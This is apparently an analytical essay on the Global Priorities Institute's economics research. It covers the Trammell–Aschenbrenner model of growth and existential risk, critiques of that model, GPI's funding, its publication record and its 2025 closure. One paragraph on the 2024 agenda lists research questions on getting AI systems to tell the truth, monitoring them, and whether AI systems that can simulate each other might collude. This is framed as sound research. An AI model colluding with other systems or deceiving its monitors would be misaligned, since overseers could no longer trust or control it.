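Transition risk comes from developing new technology, and developing it faster does not reduce the risk in the same way. If progress requires ten experiments, each with a 1% chance of destroying the world, humanity has a 90.4% chance of surviving them whether they take a decade or a millennium. Stopping after five experiments would raise the chance to 95.1%, so stagnation can be the safest choice if existing technology is harmless. Jones's 2016 paper included a "Russian roulette" model with this kind of risk.

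Trammell and Aschenbrenner allowed for other cases by making the hazard depend on the speed of development raised to a power, ζ. When ζ is 1, running experiments all at once is as risky as running them one after another, so speed makes no difference. When ζ is above 1, running many at once is more dangerous, so speed is harmful. When ζ is below 1, speed helps.

These results change under a good planner. Once society is already paying for safety, a brief acceleration lowers cumulative risk as long as ζ is below 1 + β/(γ − 1), which is 5 under the simulation's values. But this relies on safety measures that cover many experiments at once, such as testing wastewater for new diseases, which protects against every laboratory in the area. Safety equipment doesn't work this way, because each laboratory needs its own. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that in other plausible models, acceleration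 would probably not tend to lower risk even under good policy.

In the latest version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, dated 23 December 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) combine the two kinds of risk and ask which rate of technological growth minimises cumulative risk. They find that this rate is typically above zero and may easily be high. Below it, society faces no trade-off, because faster growth brings both more consumption and less risk.

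Suppose that at today's speed a stretch of development carries a cumulative state risk of 0.1 and a cumulative transition risk of 0.025, and that transition risk doubles when speed doubles. The total today is 0.125. At twice the speed, state risk falls to 0.05 and transition risk rises to 0.05, for a total of 0.1. At four times the speed, the total is back to 0.125. In this example, total risk is lowest at twice today's speed and rises beyond that.

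So growth can be too fast, which the simplified version of the paper leaves out. In a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business blog post, Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that the safest growth rate may be finite but that "as long as there is any state risk at all, it remains positive". Nobody knows whether the world is currently growing faster or slower than that rate. In 2020, in the comments on Aschenbrenner's forum post, Trammell guessed that if the current hazard was 1% per century, stopping growth might reduce it to about 0.8%, because most of the danger came from things that already existed, such as nuclear stockpiles. He agreed that the original model left out experiments that might go wrong.

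### Technology, rivalry and bad policy

David Thorstad, a philosopher then on GPI's staff, criticized the original model. According to GPI's *Summary* of his paper "High Risk, Low Reward", he thought the Kuznets curve was the best argument for a time of perils. But he objected that consumption drives the risk in Aschenbrenner's model, whereas the most worrying dangers plausibly come from the growth of technology. Without the link to consumption, the model gives no strong reason to expect people to reduce those dangers as they get richer.

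Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe that the rebuilt model survives this criticism because its hazard rises directly with technology. This answers only half of Thorstad's point, since the planner still reduces risk by giving up consumption, and the requirement that β be larger than α guarantees that this works well enough. If a dangerous discovery is cheap to use and impossible to forget, spending might not reduce the risk much. Trammell and Aschenbrenner answer that if β were not larger than α, survival would require consumption to fall towards zero, which would destroy civilisation in another way. That is a good reason to study the case where β is larger than α, but it isn't evidence that the condition holds in the real world.

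Carl Shulman, a researcher who works on catastrophic risk, objected to using a planner at all. He wrote that treating the world's safety policy as one collective choice "is assuming away approximately all of the problem". A world that chose collectively would have no nuclear weapons, and it would have prepared properly for COVID-19 after the SARS outbreak. Real countries build dangerous weapons because they fear conquest, and getting richer doesn't remove that fear. Each country also receives only part of the benefit when it makes the world safer.

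Aschenbrenner had partly anticipated this in 2019. He wrote that the best plan for an impatient public was a rough proxy for what institutions would aim at over centuries, not a prediction about any particular government. Trammell suggested comparing that plan with a world in which each country decides for itself. The 2024 version goes further and cites Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* for the view that actual policy is far from the best even at a conventional discount rate. Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply that policy only needs to become sensible eventually. They say slower growth would be safer only if policy failed badly enough, and for long enough, to outweigh the benefits of wealth.

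Shulman's objection is more serious than Thorstad's, because failures of that kind are common. The nuclear rivalry between great powers has lasted more than 75 years. If x stays at 1 forever, the hazard in the model rises without limit, and faster growth only brings catastrophe sooner. Currie's draft student thesis, *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races* (2026), is slightly more favorable to growth. If racing raises consumption, the competitors stop once they are rich enough, but they often still take more risk than a single planner would.

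Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which speeding up one technology alone increases risk. Suppose that safety improves on a fixed timetable, so that the hazard at time t is A/(1 + t)², where A is the level of the technology. If A grows like the square root of 1 + t, cumulative risk is 2 and humanity has about a 14% chance of surviving. If A grows like (1 + t)^1.5, cumulative risk is infinite and the chance is zero. The paper's basic result concerns a balanced acceleration of everything that affects risk, so it doesn't show that faster AI development would be safe if research on controlling AI failed to keep up. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) makes the related point that if transformative AI could arrive soon, a few years in which protective technologies get ahead of dangerous ones might be very valuable.

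Timing matters for the same reason. A commenter on the 2019 draft asked why its graphs covered centuries when many people expected AI to determine humanity's future within 20 to 100 years. Alex Holness-Tofts, who had studied the model closely, conceded that if AI arrived that soon, the long-run benefits of extra growth would never come. The 2024 simulation peaks around 2049, which fits short timelines better, but only because the parameters were chosen to put the peak there.

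Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, asked whether the chance of lasting forever was the right measure. A civilisation that is certain to end might still last for millions of years. Measuring average survival time instead can reverse the paper's advice. If γ were 0.5 and the other values in the 2024 simulation stayed the same, the hazard would eventually settle at 0.5% a year, after which civilisation would last another 200 years on average. Freezing technology at today's hazard of 0.1% a year would give it an average of 1,000 years. Most estimates put γ above 1, but they come from choices about work and investment, and it is a stretch to apply them to people many times richer than anyone alive.

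In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, growth makes the world safer largely because it brings severe regulation sooner, so they do not oppose regulation. In *The Risks of Stagnation*, his popular article on the first version, Aschenbrenner wrote more simply that "it is stagnation that is risky and it is growth that leads to safety". The later versions support the narrower claim that broad growth is probably safer than broad stagnation if governments will eventually respond to danger.

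### Whether preventing extinction is uniquely cost-effective

If humanity is passing through a time of perils, lowering existential risk today has enormous long-run benefits. Many longtermists conclude that nothing else a donor could do would be nearly as good. Gustav Alexandrie, one of GPI's early predoctoral fellows, and Maya Eden, the research affiliate who studied discounting across age groups, tested this conclusion in a chapter for the book *Essays on Longtermism*. They found that it does not hold in standard models of population, because other interventions can also have benefits that last as long as humanity does.

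Suppose the size of each generation is proportional to the size of the one before. A policy that makes today's population 1% larger would then make every later generation 1% larger too. Cutting the risk of extinction from 10% to 9% raises the expected number of future people by about 1.1%, so the two policies do almost the same amount of good if what matters is how many people live good lives. If resources limit the population, the extra people make no lasting difference to its size, but a policy that permanently raises the limit would. Preventing extinction may still do more good per dollar, but a donor would have to compare the costs to find out.

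## The turn to outside economists, the uptake and the 2025 closure

Eva Vivalt, an economist at the University of Toronto, succeeded Greaves as director in 2023. In the early 2010s, Vivalt had gathered studies of popular aid programmes, such as bed nets, deworming drugs and cash transfers, hoping to learn which worked best. The results varied widely from one study to the next.

Vivalt reasoned from this that if effects are hard to predict in global development, which many people have studied, they are probably harder to predict where there is less evidence. Decision-making under uncertainty would therefore remain a core subject at GPI. But GPI's economics had been mostly theory, and Vivalt wanted more empirical work, for example on forecasting and on getting officials to use evidence. Vivalt also wanted a wider network of economists at other universities, who would hear about research and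 funding opportunities and attend occasional workshops.

Much of the empirical team had posts at other universities. Of the three colleagues Vivalt named for this work, Julian Jamison was on leave from Exeter and Mattie Toma was visiting from Warwick Business School. The third, Benjamin Tereick, was one of the two postdocs who had arrived in 2020. Vivalt was also on leave and had to return to Toronto that autumn to teach.

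### The economics agenda of 2024

The Global Priorities Institute (2024) spent almost two years on a new research agenda and then split it into three, for philosophy, economics and psychology. Its *Economics Research Agenda* (2024) came out in November, four years after the complaint that the economics in the joint agenda read as if philosophers had written it.

Vivalt's interests are clearest in the part on evidence. One question there is how much cost-effectiveness varies across charitable programmes, and a donor who knows this can correct a noisy estimate. Suppose that programmes of some kind produce 10 units of benefit per £1,000 on average, with a standard deviation of 5, and that a single study of a new programme reports 40 units, with a standard error of 10. If both distributions are normal, the donor should expect about 16 units rather than 40.

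In 2021 GPI had hoped that long-range forecasting would become a main area for its economists. The new agenda raised a doubt, based on work by Millner and Heyen, that short-term forecasts may be worth more than long-term ones if people can adapt gradually. A farmer who can change crops every spring mostly needs to know about next year, while someone planting an orchard has to think decades ahead. GPI wanted to know how many real decisions can be adjusted as easily as the farmer's.

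A section on modelling artificial agents departed furthest from the older agendas. Economists have theorised extensively about how an employer can get good work from someone whose interests differ from the employer's and whom the employer can't always watch. GPI asked whether the same tools could make AI systems tell the truth, and how to monitor these systems as people hand them more tasks. It also asked whether AI systems that can simulate one another would find it easier to collude.

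Longtermism, which had organised the 2019 agenda, no longer had its own section, and discounting lost its section too. GPI now gave discounting as an example of a question that others had studied in detail, roughly as Greaves and MacAskill had in 2017, but it still listed the right rate of pure time preference among the values to settle. The theory of perfect altruism was narrowed to a question about how altruists should spend their money when their spending changes prices. The timing of giving remained, as did coordination between donors.

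This is much closer to what an economist would expect than the 2017 version was, though it is quite general. GPI called it a draft and stressed that most entries were broad themes in which researchers still had to find questions for individual papers, which is a large part of a doctoral student's work.

Ozzie Gooen, who works on forecasting, commented that the forecasting part focused too much on adjusting human judgement. He thought improving the judgement of AI systems was more urgent and probably easier, since training people in something like Bayesian statistics is slow and expensive. Vivalt replied that his point could well have merit.

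### Funding and the "stubs"

Another commenter, lilly, asked how GPI could broaden its mission on what looked like a shrinking budget. Open Philanthropy had given GPI about $3 million roughly every six months between August 2022 and October 2023, but listed no later grants on its website. GPI had also skipped that year's Global Priorities Fellowship, its summer programme for students, and seemed to have stopped hiring postdocs.

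The grant records fit the first part of this. Open Philanthropy recommended £2,065,000 (about $2.5 million) in February 2023, followed by two grants totalling £2,395,000 (about $3.1 million). All of this money was for operational costs and came from the funder's programme on global catastrophic risks, whereas its first grants had paid for research fellows in philosophy or economics.

Vivalt accepted that the funding environment was "not as free as it was previously" but called lilly's account misleading. She said that Open Philanthropy was not GPI's only funder, that a grant could cover many years, and that the dates on the website did not match when GPI applied for money or received it. She said GPI had skipped the fellowship mainly because it took up so much of researchers' time, and because running it less often and more selectively would keep most of the benefit. Lilly corrected the original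 comment and apologised. Vivalt did not address the point about postdocs.

GPI had other donors at the start. The University of Oxford thanked Luke Ding and Shamil Chandaria alongside Open Philanthropy in *New Global Priorities Institute opens*. The share of GPI's later budget that came from people like them is not public, so it is hard to say how much one funder's decisions could affect the institute.

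In the same reply, Vivalt announced a resignation for personal reasons and described economics and psychology at GPI as just "stubs". Vivalt said that people at other institutions did most of the work GPI supported and that, apart from a visitor programme, GPI supported them with ideas, meetings and discussion rather than money.

Vivalt thought this was how it should be. Universities rarely hire many people with the same interests because they like variety, so economists who care about global priorities will end up scattered. An institute can employ postdocs and predoctoral fellows, but they leave and become faculty elsewhere. In the long run, a successful institute therefore has most of its effect through outsiders. Vivalt concluded that global priorities research "has matured", since other institutions now did most of it.

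The description of academia is fair, but it doesn't establish the conclusion. Most of the work would also be happening elsewhere if GPI had tried to build an economics group and failed. Vivalt's reading needs some evidence that GPI led outside economists to take up these questions, or at least changed what they did.

### Who wrote the economics papers

The list of publications that the Global Priorities Institute left when it closed allows a rough test. The list has 43 economics papers, excluding those on animal welfare and effective giving. In the table below, a paper counts as a staff paper if it has any staff author, and as an affiliate paper if it has an affiliate author but no staff author. The "top five" are the general journals that matter most for economists' careers: the *American Economic Review*, *Econometrica*, the *Journal of Political Economy*, the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*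 and the *Review of Economic Studies*.

| Authors | Papers | In economics journals | Of these, in the top five | In other journals or books | Working papers and reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 15 | 5 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Affiliates | 21 | 11 | 3 | 2 | 8 |
| Outsiders | 7 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Total | 43 | 18 | 4 | 6 | 19 |

About a third of the economics papers have a staff author, compared with more than four in five of the philosophy papers. The papers in top-five economics journals are Millner's and Eden's on discounting, Jones's on how a shrinking population would affect economic growth, and "The Conservation Multiplier" by Bård Harstad, who was from outside the institute.

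Even the staff row slightly overstates GPI's contribution. Vivalt wrote or co-wrote three of the five staff papers in economics journals. One, on how far impact evaluation results generalise, appeared in 2020, three years before Vivalt arrived. Another, on how policymakers update their beliefs, appeared in 2023, so Vivalt had probably done most of the work in Toronto. Toma, the visitor from Warwick, wrote the fourth paper with a co-author.

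A paper by Mota Freitas and Maldonado is perhaps the clearest case of GPI's own economics research reaching an economics journal. It concerns quadratic funding, a scheme for matching donations in which a project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions. If 100 people give £1 each, the project gets £10,000, whereas a project with a single gift of £100 gets only that £100. The scheme rewards projects that many people want, so it is a natural subject for an institute interested in how donors coordinate.

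Economics journals are slow, so some of the seven staff working papers may still appear in good ones. But Loren Fryxell, the other postdoc from 2020, had three papers on the list, all of them still working papers. "Existential Risk and Growth", the best-known of the economics papers, was also a working paper, and was written by two people who were not on the staff.

 

The affiliates' papers are weak evidence of a mature field, because Millner, Eden and Jones could all have written theirs without GPI. The count is more consistent with the view that GPI never built its own economics group than with Vivalt's view.

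### Jones and the direction of influence

Jones is the most important case because he is a leading growth economist, became a GPI affiliate and wrote the model that Aschenbrenner started from. In 2024 he published "The A.I. Dilemma" in *American Economic Review: Insights*. It is about how long society should keep using a technology that makes everyone richer but might kill everyone.

In the simplest example, AI raises growth (g) to 10% a year and brings a hazard rate (δ) of 1% a year. A year of life is initially worth six times a person's annual consumption. Using AI for a little longer adds consumption in proportion to g and puts lives at risk in proportion to δ, so society should continue until a year of life is worth ten times annual consumption (g/δ).

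The answer depends heavily on γ, the curvature of utility. If γ is 1, the value of life reaches that level only when consumption has grown about 55-fold, which takes 40 years. By then there is a 33% chance that humanity has died out. If γ is 2, extra consumption loses its value much sooner. Society stops after four and a half years, when it is 57% richer and has run a 4.4% risk of extinction.

Jones also finds that if AI cures diseases, society would accept far more risk even when γ is 2, because a death from cancer and a death in a global catastrophe count the same. A longtermist would object that extinction also prevents all future generations from existing.

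GPI seems to have had little influence on this model. The rising value of life comes from Jones's "Life and Growth", which he published two years before the institute opened. In that paper, society could already shift workers and researchers from consumer goods to life-saving technology. Aschenbrenner added an existential hazard that rises with consumption and falls with spending on safety. In Jones's basic model of AI, the hazard instead stays at 1% for as long as people use the technology. GPI hosted a public lecture by Jones and gave him an affiliation, which may have encouraged him to write about extinction, but the ideas mostly went from Jones to GPI.

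Trammell and Korinek's survey of AI and growth is a better example of influence in the other direction. It began as a GPI working paper in 2020, well before most economists were interested in the subject, and was later published in the *Annual Review of Economics*, which usually invites its authors. Trammell has also taught a course at Stanford, and he and Aschenbrenner presented their model of risk at the American Economic Association's annual meeting in January 2025. A conference session is much easier to get than a place in a good journal, but it introduces the question to economists who would never read a GPI working paper.

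GPI's predoctoral programme may matter more than any of this in the long run. GPI listed 14 placements for its alumni, all at excellent places to study economics: Berkeley, Stanford, Northwestern, Chicago (two), Georgetown, Columbia, MIT, MIT's Sloan business school, Oxford, the London School of Economics (two), Toulouse and Zurich. It did not say how many fellows it had in total, and people who could win one of its posts might have done well anyway. The success of Vivalt's strategy depends on these alumni writing about global priorities once they have to publish for a living, and for most of them it is too early to know if they will.

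### The closure

Adam Bales, a philosopher, took over as acting director when Vivalt left. GPI closed at the end of July 2025, about eight months after it published its first separate economics agenda.

In its closing statement, GPI listed 20 academic workshops, its two lecture series, the summer fellowship and the predoctoral programme. It said that a community of interested researchers would continue many parts of its work, and that the agendas still had plenty of room for further research. It gave no reason for closing and did not assess how well its plans had worked.

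Neither Oxford nor the funders appear to have explained the decision in public. Tighter funding and the loss of a director are obvious possible causes, but nobody involved has said that either was responsible. The 2024 closure of the Future of Humanity Institute, which belonged to the same faculty, does little to explain GPI's, because that institute could not recruit from early 2021, while GPI kept hiring after that.

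Nobody seems to have published an assessment of the economics in particular either. Before the closure, Lilly called GPI "in many ways, the academic cornerstone of EA" (effective altruism), but this referred to the whole institute. The closure drew so little attention that in June 2026 the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Global Priorities Institute* still described the institute as a working centre under Vivalt.

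The economists had no successor institute to join. Vivalt, Jamison and Toma had come from posts at other universities, and the affiliates had never left theirs. The philosophers did get a successor group. Weinberg (2026) reported in *New Philosophy of AI Initiatives* that Good Ventures had given the London School of Economics (LSE) $5.3 million for a Global Priorities Research Group. Andreas Mogensen and Teruji Thomas, both formerly of GPI, lead the group from a centre for the philosophy of science, and it focuses mainly on philosophical research into the effects of transformative AI.

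LSE's *Research Officers for the Global Priorities Research Group (GPRG)* advertised two four-year postdoctoral posts for people who could publish in leading philosophy journals, though the university would consider a doctorate in another relevant subject. PhilEvents' *1st London Workshop on Global Priorities Research* lists the group's first workshop for December 2026. The workshop is on philosophical questions, and Greaves is among the speakers.

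The new grant is the closest thing to a funder's judgement on the two halves of GPI, but it is ambiguous. A foundation can only choose among the proposals it receives, and there may have been no group of economists left to submit one.
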